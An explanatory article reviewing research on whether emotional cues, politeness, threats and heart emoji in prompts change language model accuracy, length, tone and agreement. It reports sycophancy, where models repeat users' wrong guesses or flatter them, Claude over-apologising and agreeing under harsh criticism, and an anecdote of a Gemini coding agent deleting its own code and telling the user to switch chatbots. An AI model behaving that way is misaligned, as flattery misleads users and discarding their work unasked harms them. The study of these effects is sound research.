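# Emotional cues and heart emoji in prompts: whether they change what language models answer

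## What an emotional cue is and what it could change

A language model is a program that answers a typed request, called a prompt, by continuing the text. An emotional cue is any word, sentence or symbol in a prompt that expresses or appeals to feeling without adding information about the task. People who use models such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini often include encouragement, pleas, thanks, heart emoji and occasionally threats in their prompts, and many believe that these improve the answers. Researchers disagree about what emotional cues do, partly because they have tested different cues and partly because they have measured different things in the answers.

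Take a small piece of shop arithmetic, sent in five versions:

- Neutral: "A jacket costs £80 after a 20% discount. What was the full price? I think £96."
- With encouragement: "A jacket costs £80 after a 20% discount. What was the full price? I think £96. You can do this, I believe in you."
- With distress: "I'm so upset right now. A jacket costs £80 after a 20% discount. What was the full price? I think £96."
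- With politeness: "Would you be so kind as to help me? A jacket costs £80 after a 20% discount. What was the full price? I think £96."
- With a heart: "A jacket costs £80 after a 20% discount. What was the full price? I think £96. ❤️"

The right answer is £100 every time, and nothing in the added words helps with the sum. It is easy to get £96 by mistakenly adding a fifth to the sale price.

An emotional stimulus is a fixed sentence that a user adds to a prompt to motivate the model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote eleven of these for *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, including "This is very important to my career", and put them after the original prompt for every task. They drew on psychological theories about what motivates people, such as the opinion of others, confidence in one's own ability, and seeing a setback in a new way. Some of the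 sentences also give the model instructions. One that tells it to take another look is close to an ordinary instruction to check the work, so if it improves the answer, the emotional content may have little to do with the improvement.

Distress is different because the user states their own feeling and asks nothing extra of the model. Such a statement, placed around the task, is called emotional framing. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested it with six emotions: happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise. They had a model write sentences of five to eight words, such as "I feel like crying over this mess", and put each one before the question. The model was told not to change the question's numbers, scope or difficulty. In a separate test, they varied only the strength of the emotion, from "I am sad" through "I am very sad" to "I am extremely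 sad".

Politeness need not express any feeling. "Could you please" is mostly convention, and a person can write it while furious. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) uses linguistic theory to sort prompts into politeness that builds rapport, politeness that hedges and defers, plain directness, and two kinds of rudeness. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026) uses a simpler scale from very polite to very rude, then extends it at the polite end with a prefix that calls the model the greatest of human inventions and at the rude end with one that threatens to destroy it if it gets the question wrong. These added prefixes are strong emotional cues rather than further degrees of politeness or rudeness.

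A heart emoji is the least explicit of these cues. It doesn't specify a feeling or what is at stake, and a reader could take it for affection, thanks or decoration. Software encodes it for the model as text, in much the same way as the words around it.

### How a few added words can change an answer

Before a model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, or parts of emoji. The model takes in the whole sequence and calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one and adds it to the end of the sequence. The model then repeats the calculation with the longer sequence, so the answer is produced one token at a time.

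The model uses every token in the prompt each time it predicts the next token, so adding "please" or a heart changes the probabilities, though perhaps only very slightly. Suppose the model has written "The full price was £", and after the neutral prompt it gives "100" a probability of 90% and "96" a probability of 6%. With the distressed sentence in front, those probabilities might be 88% and 8%. If the software always picks the most probable token, as in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the answer stays the same. If it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, as chat services commonly do, a user would have to send the prompt many times to notice a difference.

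A small nudge from an emotional cue can visibly change the answer in two ways. On a hard question, the leading candidates may be nearly tied, say 51% to 49%, so a small shift can change which one the model picks. An early change can also affect the rest of the answer, because the model bases each new word on the text so far. If the distressed prompt makes the model begin with "I'm sorry you're having a hard day" instead of the price, that opening influences what it writes next.

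Any change of wording can change a model's output, a tendency researchers call prompt sensitivity, so it is unsurprising that an emotional cue does too. It is more useful to ask how much the cue changes the output, in which direction, and on which measure. Dobariya and Kumar show how much the size and direction can vary between models. They gave four low-cost models from OpenAI and Google 570 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, in seven tones. GPT-4o answered between 79.3% and 81.3% correctly across the tones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ranged from 60.5% after lavish flattery to 73.0% after a polite request. Compared with the neutral prompt, threats lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy by about 11 percentage points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 1.3. (A rise from 80% to 82% is two percentage points, but a relative rise of 2.5%.) The neutral prompt had no prefix, so these comparisons mix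 the effect of emotion with the effect of extra text. The models were also small or ageing by 2026. Still, anyone claiming that threats "work" or "backfire" needs to name the model.

### Five outcomes that need separate measures

Accuracy, the share of answers that match a known correct answer, is the easiest outcome to check. For arithmetic, Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as right only if the number matched exactly, and for multiple choice only if the model picked the right option. But accuracy leaves out most of what a user sees. Dobariya and Kumar told their models to reply with a single letter and no explanation, which made right answers easy to count but meant the replies could not become longer, kinder or more flattering.

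An answer can have more words or tokens without containing more information. In *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, Elsweiler and colleagues (2026) therefore counted the tokens in answers separately from the new, useful facts. They simulated 18,000 conversations about recipes with users of five degrees of politeness. Whether rudeness makes answers longer or shorter is unsettled. In their review of earlier work, Mehta and colleagues describe one experiment in which rude prompts drew shorter answers from ChatGPT, and the cooking conversations as a case where rude users got wordy, less efficient answers.

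Tone is how warm, enthusiastic or cold the answer sounds. Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, had a model grade the tone of answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The grader had to ignore the user's messages, so that a cheerful question would not make the answer look cheerful.

Judged quality is a score that a person or another model gives to an open-ended answer. Essays, advice and plans have to be scored this way because they have no answer key, and nearly everything else on this list can affect the score. Mehta and colleagues scored answers on eight factors, including clarity, depth, conciseness and readability, and found average scores up to 11% higher with polite prompts, though not in every language or model. Such a gain may come from a better grasp of the subject or from more pleasant presentation.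 The difference matters because in Arena votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Arena warns that this figure is observational, since warm answers may also happen to be better.

Agreement with the user is the outcome most easily mistaken for helpfulness. Researchers use the term sycophancy when a model agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy. A direct test puts a wrong belief in the prompt. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model Behavior* (Patel, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the user asks for the missing element in sodium bicarbonate and suggests nitrogen. The element is hydrogen, and a sycophantic model says nitrogen. However, the paper's own sycophancy score comes from a model that decided which of two replies was more positive. That is closer to a measure of tone, since a warm reply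 can still tell the user that they are wrong.

An invented example shows how one of these outcomes can occur without another. Suppose a user sends ten questions like the one about the jacket, each with a wrong guess attached, then sends the same ten again with "I'm so upset right now" in front of each.

| Outcome | Neutral prompts | With the distressed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7 of 10 correct | 7 of 10 correct |
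| Average length | 30 words | 75 words |
| Tone | matter-of-fact | comforting |
| Judged quality, from a rater who does not redo the sums | 6 out of 10 | 8 out of 10 |
| Agreement: answers that repeat the user's wrong guess | 1 | 3 |

The model gets three questions wrong in each round. In the first, it makes two mistakes of its own and repeats one of the user's. In the second, it repeats the user's wrong guess all three times and apologises for their bad day. Researchers measuring these rounds correctly would report a large improvement if they collected ratings, no effect if they counted correct answers, and a problem if they looked for flattery.

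### Where a response to feeling could come from

A model can react to a sad user without anyone programming it to. The reaction could enter at three places, and we would expect rather different results from each.

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so a model needs some grasp of how emotion shapes writing to predict it well, as Anthropic researchers Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, that correspond to particular emotions and influence what the model writes, including how sycophantic it is. They stress that this does not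 imply that the model feels anything. On this account, an emotional cue could pull the answer towards whatever tends to follow such words in human writing, perhaps careful work after a plea about a career or consolation after a confession of sadness. Experiments are needed to show which of these happens and whether the model also gets better at tasks such as arithmetic.

In preference training, which comes later, people or models standing in for them compare answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. This favours correct answers if the raters check facts, but it also favours warm and agreeable answers if they like warmth and dislike being contradicted. It may then teach the model to be warmer and more agreeable when a user is upset or enthusiastic. Arena visitors' liking for positive answers suggests how human judgement can influence a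 model, although these visitors are not a developer's raters.

A system prompt is text that the company or developer running a chat service places before the user's own words. It involves no training, and the model processes it as tokens like the rest. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) instructs the model to use a warm tone, give brief, focused answers, and put the person's wellbeing before the task as asked when that person is in crisis or expresses distress. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows these prompts from version to version, quotes a newer rule for Claude Fable 5.1 in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), which says the model need not apologise to a user who is needlessly rude. An older Anthropic prompt told Claude not to use emoji unless the person gave it reason to.

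Written rules of this kind could make one app respond strongly to a user's feelings and another app not respond to them at all, even if both run the same model. They also make it harder to apply experimental results to everyday use. Researchers usually query the model through a programming interface, where they choose the system prompt or leave it out. When someone types the same sad sentence into the app, the response depends on both the model and the company's rules. Reading the published rules is not enough to fully separate the two effects, because some of the instructions Claude receives are missing from the published text, as Willison found.

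### Three views of what the cues do

The oldest of the three main views is that emotional cues improve models' answers. Li and colleagues argue that models respond to motivating sentences somewhat as people do, and they report gains on tasks with known answers and in human ratings.

Zhao and colleagues found that adding a fixed emotional sentence to a prompt usually changes accuracy very little, sometimes raising it slightly and sometimes lowering it.

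The remaining view is that the cues mainly make the model more agreeable. Patel and colleagues found that joyful and encouraging sentences written by a model made GPT-4o mini's replies more positive but changed its accuracy by about 2% at most. They tested no other model and ran no significance tests.

The last two views are compatible, as the jacket example shows, since one concerns right answers and the other concerns manner. The main dispute is over the claim that emotional cues improve answers. It is about whether the reported gains are larger than those from any other rewording of the same prompt, and whether judged quality measures anything beyond length and tone. Evidence from inside the models leaves another question open, since an emotion concept that alters behaviour under laboratory conditions might or might not do so when a user types a sad sentence. The heart emoji needs separate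 evidence because results for whole sentences of encouragement or distress may not carry over to a single symbol.

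## The case that emotional cues improve the work

People who believe that emotional cues improve a model's work think that a model can often do better than it does by default, and that adding a sentence about high stakes, confidence or disappointment can draw out the better answer without retraining. They cite experiments published since 2023 and the experience of people who use these models all day.

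### EmotionPrompt

The view comes mostly from Li and colleagues, who called their method EmotionPrompt. They based their eleven stimuli on three theories from psychology. Self-monitoring, in which people adjust their behaviour to how others will see it, led to the sentence about the user's career and to challenges such as "You'd better be sure." Social cognitive theory holds that people who believe in their own ability set themselves harder goals and persist for longer, and it led to "Take pride in your work and give it your best." Cognitive emotion regulation theory, which concerns reinterpreting a setback more positively, led to the prompts that ask the model to look again. One of the eleven isn't emotional and only requests a confidence score between 0 and 1. Another combines that request with a plea about the user's career and a request for reasons.

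The researchers tried the sentences on 45 tasks. Twenty-four came from Instruction Induction, a set of simple exercises such as making a noun plural, adding two numbers or naming the larger of two animals. The other 21 came from BIG-Bench, a collection of problems too hard for most models at the time. The six models, all now outdated, were Flan-T5-Large, Vicuna, BLOOM, Llama 2, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4.

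For comparison, Li and colleagues ran the original prompts, which human experts had written, and the same prompts with "Let's think step by step" added. They also ran prompts written by a program called Automatic Prompt Engineer, with and without the emotional stimuli.

For the emotional prompts, Li and colleagues report the average score of all eleven stimuli in an "avg" row and the best score among them in a "max" row. Suppose three sentences score 50, 52 and 57 on a task where the plain prompt scores 52. The avg is 53 and the max is 57. Someone who picks a sentence at random can expect the avg. To get the max, they would have to know in advance which sentence works best, and Li and colleagues could only find that out by marking the answers.

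These are averages over the six models, using the prompts that human experts wrote. Instruction Induction scores are accuracy. On the BIG-Bench scale, 0 is random guessing and 100 is the level of a human expert.

| Test | Original prompt | With "Let's think step by step" | Emotional stimuli, avg | Emotional stimuli, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, no worked examples | 51.65 | 46.74 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
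| Instruction Induction, five worked examples | 47.97 | 46.15 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| BIG-Bench, no worked examples | 10.16 | 10.37 | 10.61 | 11.92 |

Without worked examples, a typical stimulus raised accuracy on Instruction Induction by a third of a percentage point, and three of the six models, including GPT-4, did slightly worse with one. The results with five worked examples support the view much better, with an average gain of about two points and improvements in all six models. The paper became known for far larger figures, relative improvements of 8.00% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench, which both come from the max rows.

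No single stimulus worked best on every benchmark. The one about the user's career did best on Instruction Induction but poorly on BIG-Bench, where the long combined stimulus came first. Li and colleagues conclude that different tasks need different stimuli, which is plausible but doesn't help a user choose one for a new task. They also suggest that larger models may benefit more, but their figures give this little support. Even in the row of maximum scores, GPT-4 gained 0.85 points on Instruction Induction without examples, while the much smaller Vicuna gained 9.58.

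Li and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to provoke false answers, and used trained models to grade each answer as true or false and as informative or uninformative. Averaged over the stimuli, ChatGPT's share of true answers rose from 75% to 80% and its share of informative ones from 53% to 68%. Vicuna's true answers also rose, from 77% to 82%, but its informative answers fell from 32% to 5%, so it was mostly avoiding falsehoods by saying very little. As further support, they cite higher human ratings for GPT-4's open-ended answers and an analysis of which words in the prompt most influenced the output.

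### Insults instead of encouragement

If encouragement works by making a task seem important, discouragement might work too. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *NegativePrompt* with ten unkind or unhappy sentences. Two of them had worked on EmotionPrompt, and their new study used the same 45 tasks and the same models except BLOOM.

They again based their sentences on psychology. Cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs or actions conflict and may relieve by trying harder, inspired lines such as "Perhaps this task is just beyond your skill set." Social comparison theory, which holds that people compete when they see others doing better, inspired "Everyone else managed to do it; why can't you?" In the last three sentences, which draw on research into stress and coping, the user complains of jealousy, regret or boredom.

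On Instruction Induction without worked examples, the insults lowered the average score from 56.08 to 54.37, although the max was 62.03. With five examples, the average rose from 59.47 to 64.15 and every model improved. That gain of 4.7 points is the largest average effect in either paper, and it doesn't depend on choosing the best sentence. On BIG-Bench the average rose only slightly, from 14.31 to 14.96, with a max of 18.37. As with EmotionPrompt, the headline figures (12.89% and 46.25%) are relative changes calculated from the max rows.

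Wang and colleagues suggest that negative sentences make a model more cautious, so that it analyses a question more thoroughly. Their TruthfulQA results fit greater caution better than more thorough analysis. ChatGPT's true answers rose from 72% to 74% while its informative ones fell from 34% to 31%, and Vicuna showed the same pattern more strongly. A model that commits itself less often will make fewer false statements even if its analysis is no more thorough.

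The two papers also report worryingly different scores for the same models without emotional stimuli. With five examples, Llama 2 scored 5.08 on Instruction Induction in the EmotionPrompt experiments and 59.39 in the NegativePrompt ones. Vicuna's share of true answers on TruthfulQA was 77% in one paper and 39% in the other. Some settings differed, but whatever changed between the experiments affected the scores far more than the emotional sentences did, so it is hard to put much weight on average gains of a point or two.

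It also seems odd at first that praise and insults should both help. Defenders can reply that both suggest the user cares how the task turns out. It is also possible that almost any extra sentence would have changed the scores about as much.

### Emotional feedback on wrong answers

EmotionPrompt and NegativePrompt add one sentence before the model has tried anything. Pinto, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *HEART*, a Google project whose paper the team revised in 2026, use emotion as feedback after a failure. They think models tend to get stuck in a wrong line of reasoning and defend it, and that a change in emotional tone can shake them out of it. The procedure runs as follows:

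1. The model answers a question ten times, reasoning step by step. A checker that knows the right answer looks at all ten. If any is right, the model gets credit for the question and the process stops.
2. If all ten are wrong, the software picks one at random and sends it back to the model with emotionally worded feedback, using different phrases to produce ten new answers.
3. The checker looks again. If the model still has no right answer, the feedback switches from encouraging to critical, or back again, and the process repeats for up to four rounds of feedback.

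Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the feedback phrases, five for each of six emotions, and the researchers edited them. A happy one tells the model that its answer isn't quite right but that the user is confident it can get there. A fearful one reads, "This response has filled me with dread about your comprehension." According to the theory, negative feedback narrows attention and helps the model find errors, while positive feedback widens its search for new ideas. The phrases don't divide neatly into positive and negative, though. The researchers classed surprise as positive, but one of its phrases is "I can't believe this is difficult for you; I had higher expectations."

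Pinto and colleagues tested models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek on much harder tasks than EmotionPrompt's. The tests included Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), olympiad mathematics and physics, the AIME mathematics contest, and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They compared HEART with step-by-step prompting, with an instruction to wait and re-examine the problem, and with "self-reflection", a set of ten unemotional prompts such as "Are you sure?" Every multi-round method used the same checker.

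On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 12.4% with a plain prompt, 46.1% with self-reflection and 56.9% with HEART. Claude 4 Sonnet went from 44.6% with self-reflection to 59.1% with HEART. Gemini 3 Pro, which had by far the best score with a plain prompt (40.8%), gained less from the emotional cues. It scored 68.6% with self-reflection and 72.2% with HEART, and the margins of error overlap slightly. GPT-5 nano solved more AIME 2025 problems with self-reflection than with HEART, and DeepSeek-Reasoner did better on olympiad physics with ordinary step-by-step prompting. But HEART came first in most comparisons, often by several points, which is a much stronger result than EmotionPrompt's.

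However, a HEART score is the share of questions on which the model produced at least one right answer in up to fifty attempts, because the checker knows the correct answer when it makes its selection. The researchers call this score an upper bound. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten blind guesses would include the right one about 94% of the time. The method as described can be used only by someone who already has a way to recognise the right answer, such as a student with an answer key or a programmer with a reliable test. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, self-reflection without emotional cues accounts for about 34 of the 44 points gained over the plain prompt.

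The comparison with self-reflection is also uneven because HEART's feedback often states that the model's answer was wrong, whereas "Are you sure?" and "Reflect on your response" leave that open. Knowing that an answer is wrong rules it out, which could also explain why revised answers differed more from the first failed attempt under HEART than under the other methods. Pinto and colleagues take this difference as a sign that emotion helps the model move on from a failed approach.

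They did test neutral versions of the feedback, which kept each phrase's instruction but removed the emotion. This made little difference on GPQA Diamond. On Humanity's Last Exam, accuracy was about 47% with fearful feedback and 39% with its neutral version, and about 45% with disgusted feedback and 40% with its neutral version. These gaps are the paper's best evidence that the emotion itself contributes something. The evidence would be more convincing if the neutral prompts matched the emotional ones in length and position but carried no feeling. Most of the neutral versions are much shorter, and they leave out information along with the emotion. One fearful phrase includes a warning that the model's answer suggests a fundamental misunderstanding of the material, while its neutral counterpart is just "Please revisit this." A fairer neutral version would include the same warning without expressing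 worry. Some of the supposedly neutral phrases also still put pressure on the model, including "You are capable of much better, so prove it."

Longer reasoning might also explain part of the gain. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash used 54% more tokens with HEART than with step-by-step prompting, while self-reflection added only 7%. But longer reasoning can't explain all of the gain, because Claude 4 Sonnet used 9% fewer tokens with HEART than with step-by-step prompting and scored far higher.

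The coding experiment avoids the problem of using the correct answers to select among the model's responses. Pinto and colleagues had the model write ten test cases for each LiveCodeBench problem, produce ten candidate programs and merge them into one. If the merged program failed the model's tests, the model received emotional feedback and tried again. The researchers ran only the final program on the benchmark's official tests, which were hidden from the model. On hard problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 60.8% with HEART and 57.0% with self-reflection, a difference of about 13 problems out of 350. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 60.2% with HEART and 54.5% with self-reflection. For the small open model Gemma 3 12B, both methods scored 3.7%, below the plain prompt's 4.3%. A gain of four to six points on hard programming problems would be worthwhile, but the researchers give no margins of error and report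 no version of the coding test with neutral feedback.

### An imagined audience

Psychologists have long observed that people often perform better when someone is watching, an effect they call social facilitation. In *Let My Crush See Me*, Udandarao tested for this effect in a language model. His neutral prompt was "Answer the following question." His other prompt began "Your crush is secretly watching how you answer" and asked for the model's "best possible effort". He tested only Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, with software that always picked the most probable token.

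| Task | Neutral prompt | With the watching crush |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (50 questions) | 54.0% | 68.0% |
| Science, multiple choice (20 questions) | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| True-or-false logic | 87.6% | 99.6% |
| Judging what caused an event | 74.3% | 60.4% |
| Working out dates | 84.8% | 87.6% |

The crush prompt did better on four of the five tasks. The mathematics gain is less impressive when counted in questions: 34 right instead of 27. In science, it is two right instead of one. A score of 5% on multiple-choice science is far below the score expected from guessing, which suggests that the software often failed to find the answer in what the model wrote. Some of the gains could therefore come from answers in a format the software could read, rather than from better reasoning.

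The 14-point drop on questions about causes is as large as the gain in mathematics. The drops on this task were even larger when Udandarao told the model to think step by step. He relates them to findings that deliberation can hurt performance on questions people answer by intuition.

More elaborate versions of the prompt, with flattery and a crush who would be impressed only by the highest effort, mostly did worse than the short one. But the short prompt adds both an observer and a request for the best possible effort, and Udandarao had no version that asked for effort without the crush. The request for effort alone could explain the whole effect.

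### Why careful human text could explain the gains

The usual explanation for these improvements is that a model learns during pretraining how emotion affects human writing. People write differently when something depends on the answer. A reply to "quick question, no rush" may be a guess in half a sentence, whereas a reply to someone who must file a legal document tomorrow is more likely to go through the steps and check the details. If a prompt resembles the opening of a high-stakes exchange, careful writing becomes a more probable continuation. This explanation doesn't require the model to feel pressure or want to impress anyone.

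Udandarao calls his version of this "representational priming", meaning that the cue activates a more precise way of responding that the model learned from human writing. Anthropic has a related account of how a model comes to behave like an assistant. Developers train it to play a character but cannot specify the character's behavior in every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it learned about people in pretraining. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose idea of what the character feels affects the performance.

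The explanation has some appeal because it predicts where a cue should help. Careful writing can prevent a slip on a task the model is able to do, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. One of Udandarao's examples fits this prediction. It asks about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. With the neutral prompt, the model worked out that half of two is one, but answered two without adding the one. With the crush prompt, it wrote out the sum and answered three.

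So far, though, researchers have mostly offered this explanation after seeing the results. Udandarao, Li and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues did not measure whether human text about high stakes is more careful, or whether that text shapes the model's answers. People under pressure also panic, hedge and make mistakes, and people often respond to a worried stranger with reassurance. Insults fit the explanation even less well, since people do not reliably become more thorough after reading one. If the same explanation can cover praise, insults, dread and being watched by a crush, it rules out very little. Researchers would need to predict which cues should fail, and then test those cues.

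### What practitioners report

Many people believe in encouraging models because it seems to work for them. In *The scientific case for being nice to your chatbot*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, programmers describe using kind words to spur on their coding agents, which are models that write and run code over many steps. The article is also the original source of an often-cited remark by Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies what it calls model psychiatry. Speaking only of Claude models, Lindsey said that "pumping them up a bit" can do a fair amount of good. He called this anecdotal and added that users should still tell a model when it has done something wrong.

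In Lindsey's experience, coding agents often fail because they don't try hard enough or give up on a difficult task, and encouragement makes them persist. EmotionPrompt's one-step exercises, such as making a noun plural, could hardly detect this effect because they require almost no persistence. A defender of emotional cues can fairly say that most of the experiments tested the wrong kind of task. HEART's coding test comes closer, but its software controls when the model tries again, so it doesn't measure whether encouragement stops an agent from quitting.

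Platformer also describes an agent that did quit. Duncan Haldane, co-founder of the chip company JITX, was using Gemini when it ran into trouble, deleted the code it had written and told him to switch to another chatbot. He replied that it had done well so far and was "ok, even when things are hard", and it eventually finished the job. Nobody knows whether a neutral reply such as "Please continue" would have worked as well.

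According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Internal Philosopher Claims Claude Shows Signs of 'Anxiety' When Users Are Harsh*, Anthropic's in-house philosopher, Amanda Askell, finds that newer versions of Claude can respond to harsh criticism by hedging, apologising too much and agreeing too readily. She suspects that they have learned to expect critical users from all the online complaints about earlier models. Her observation seems to conflict with NegativePrompt, where insults often raised scores, although that experiment used older models and short tasks that left little room to apologise. She also recommends positive instructions, but by this she means telling the model what to do instead of what to avoid, which has nothing to do with emotion.

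TechRadar's *Swearing at ChatGPT or Claude?* reports that the AI company Searchable analysed more than 8 million messages to AI tools. After a complaint without abuse, the chatbot resolved the problem in its next reply 35% of the time, compared with 24% when the user swore at it or insulted it. The difference may not be due to the abuse, because people probably swear more when a problem is hard or the chatbot has already failed several times, and those problems are less likely to get solved whatever the user types. The comparison is also between abuse and ordinary complaint, so it doesn't measure the effect of praise.

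Jindong Wang, who worked on both EmotionPrompt and NegativePrompt, has since described the effect more modestly than either paper's abstract does. He says in NDTV's *Can You Hurt AI By Being Cruel?* that the way people talk to AI can either help or disrupt its performance.

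## The case that correct answers stay almost the same

People who hold this view accept that an emotional sentence can change a model's answer to a particular question, but they think that over hundreds of questions with known answers, the model gets about as many right with the sentence as without it. Zhao and colleagues supply the most direct evidence. They compared each of six emotions separately with the plain prompt, so their conclusion doesn't depend on picking the best sentence after scoring the answers, as EmotionPrompt's headline figures do.

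### One emotional sentence before the question

Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, three models that anyone can download, on six collections of questions. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MedQA-US medical exam questions, BoolQ yes-or-no questions about a short passage, and OpenBookQA multiple-choice questions that need common sense. SocialIQA covers people's behaviour and reactions in everyday situations, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks of many kinds. The researchers set the temperature to 0 so that the models always produced the most probable token, and a changed answer would almost always come from the added words rather than chance.

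The GSM8K tests also included a fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and paraphrases of the problem itself. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the lowest and highest results among the six emotions.

| Model | No emotion | Emotional sentence in front | Paraphrased problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.97 | 94.62 to 95.42 | 88.36 to 93.47 |
| GPT-OSS | 94.67 | 92.87 to 94.90 | 86.96 to 92.19 |
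| Llama 3.3 | 95.00 | 94.62 to 95.12 | 87.18 to 93.32 |
| Qwen3 | 93.93 | 93.74 to 94.15 | 86.66 to 92.65 |

With DeepSeek, sadness gave the best result and surprise the worst, and both were within half a percentage point of the plain prompt. GPT-OSS was the least steady. Five of the six emotions lowered its score, anger by 1.8 points. Moving the emotional sentence to the middle or end of the problem made little difference, since every result stayed within 1.3 points of the plain prompt.

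On the other five collections, most changes were also close to zero. MedQA-US was about as stable as GSM8K. Fixed emotional sentences tended to lower accuracy slightly on OpenBookQA, and a few emotions caused larger drops on BIG-Bench Hard. The biggest effects were on SocialIQA, but they had no consistent direction, and an emotion that helped one model could hurt another. Zhao and colleagues suggest that emotional context matters more when a question already concerns people's intentions and relationships. That is plausible, because "I feel like crying over this mess" could pass for a clue about a character's feelings when it precedes a story about a quarrel, but it is irrelevant to a sum about apples.

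Strengthening the wording from "I am sad" to "I am extremely sad" changed accuracy on MedQA-US only slightly. Accuracy fell a little for some models and emotions, stayed the same for others, and sometimes recovered slightly at the highest strength.

Qwen3-14B scored about the same on medical questions whether GPT-4o or graduate students wrote the emotional sentences. GPT-4o wrote those for the main experiment, and some are theatrical, such as "I'm absolutely terrified of making the wrong decision here" for a medical ethics question. To check whether this mattered, four graduate students wrote their own versions for 250 medical questions. For the same question and emotion, theirs was "I'm really worried about this medical situation." Only 219 of the questions had a usable answer key, and the team tested only one model, so the comparison could have missed a small difference.

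### When the emotion runs through the whole question

Paraphrasing lowered scores much more than adding a sentence did. Every score for paraphrased problems in the table is below the score for the plain prompt, and DeepSeek's fell to 88.36% on the problems paraphrased to express surprise. Zhao and colleagues conclude that rewording a mathematics problem does more harm than adding emotion to it.

However, the paper's figures can't separate the effect of emotion from the effect of paraphrasing, because they include a paraphrased score for each emotion but none for a paraphrase without emotion. The paraphrased problems probably expressed the emotion in their own wording, since a neutral paraphrase would have needed only one score per model. The paper also describes no check that the paraphrased problems still had the same answers.

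Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) made the missing comparison in *TEMPER*. They trained a model to rewrite questions in an emotional tone while keeping every number and relationship, and they filtered out rewrites that changed the problem. They turned 900 mathematics and science questions into 5,400 emotional versions and tested eighteen models on them. They also had another model write longer, unemotional versions of the same questions, aiming for the average length of the emotional ones.

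In one of the problems, a man called Elvis drives west for 5 hours and then east for 8 hours at 18 miles per hour, which leaves him 54 miles from home. A small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, gave the correct distance from home for the original problem and for a padded, unemotional version. When the problem described the trip as disgusting, the speed as pathetic and Elvis as filthy, the model answered 234, the total distance he drove.

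Emotional rewriting lowered accuracy by roughly 2 to 10 points, depending on the model and the test. The unemotional versions raised or lowered it by about one point on average. Across twelve open models, average accuracy on GSM8K was 78.6% for the original problems, 77.3% for the padded ones and 73.5% for the emotional ones. Accuracy fell most with disgust and least with joy.

These results are evidence against the idea that emotion never affects correctness, but they may not apply to every emotional prompt. From several rewrites of each question, Dokme and colleagues kept the one that differed most from the original. The padded versions they used for comparison also seem to change the questions less than the emotional versions do. In the example they print, the padding mostly inserts words such as "initially" and "steadily" into the original sentences, whereas the emotional version restructures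 them.

They partly addressed this second problem by rewriting the questions in archaic and bureaucratic English. Neither style noticeably reduced accuracy in the two small models they tested. A third style, which described decay and grime in a flat voice without emotion words, lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points. The distraction may therefore come from vivid, unpleasant detail, whether or not anyone expresses a feeling.

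The two sets of results are fairly consistent. A separate emotional sentence leaves the question intact and accuracy hardly changes, while emotion woven through the question makes the relevant facts harder to pick out and accuracy falls. Typing "I'm so upset right now" before a clear question is much closer to the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, and mixing the facts into a long rant is closer to the one by Dokme and colleagues. Neither experiment suggests that emotion makes a model generally more accurate.

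### Polite and rude prompts

Studies of politeness in prompts have reported contradictory headline findings. In 2024, Yin and colleagues tested prompts in English, Chinese and Japanese and concluded that impolite prompts often made models perform worse, although very polite ones did not reliably help. Their rudest English prompt, which called the model a scumbag, increased errors in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, but GPT-4 showed no such pattern. According to Dobariya and Kumar's summary of the study, GPT-4 scored 76.47% with the rudest of eight prompts and 75.82% with the politest, and its best and worst scores came from two neighbouring levels in the middle of the scale.

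Dobariya and Kumar then reported the opposite in the first, short version of *Mind Your Tone*, from October 2025. ChatGPT-4o answered 80.8% of questions correctly with very polite prompts and 84.8% with very rude ones, and accuracy rose with each step from polite to rude. There were only 50 questions, so the gap amounts to two questions.

Two months later, *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reused the same kind of polite and rude openings in a larger test and found small differences, mostly in favour of polite or neutral prompts.

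| | Dobariya and Kumar, October 2025 | Cai and colleagues, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | ChatGPT-4o | GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout |
| Questions | 50, generated with ChatGPT | 1,446 exam questions in six subjects |
| Tones | five | three: very polite, neutral, very rude |
| Runs of each question | 10 | 10 |
| Unit in the statistics | the run | the question |
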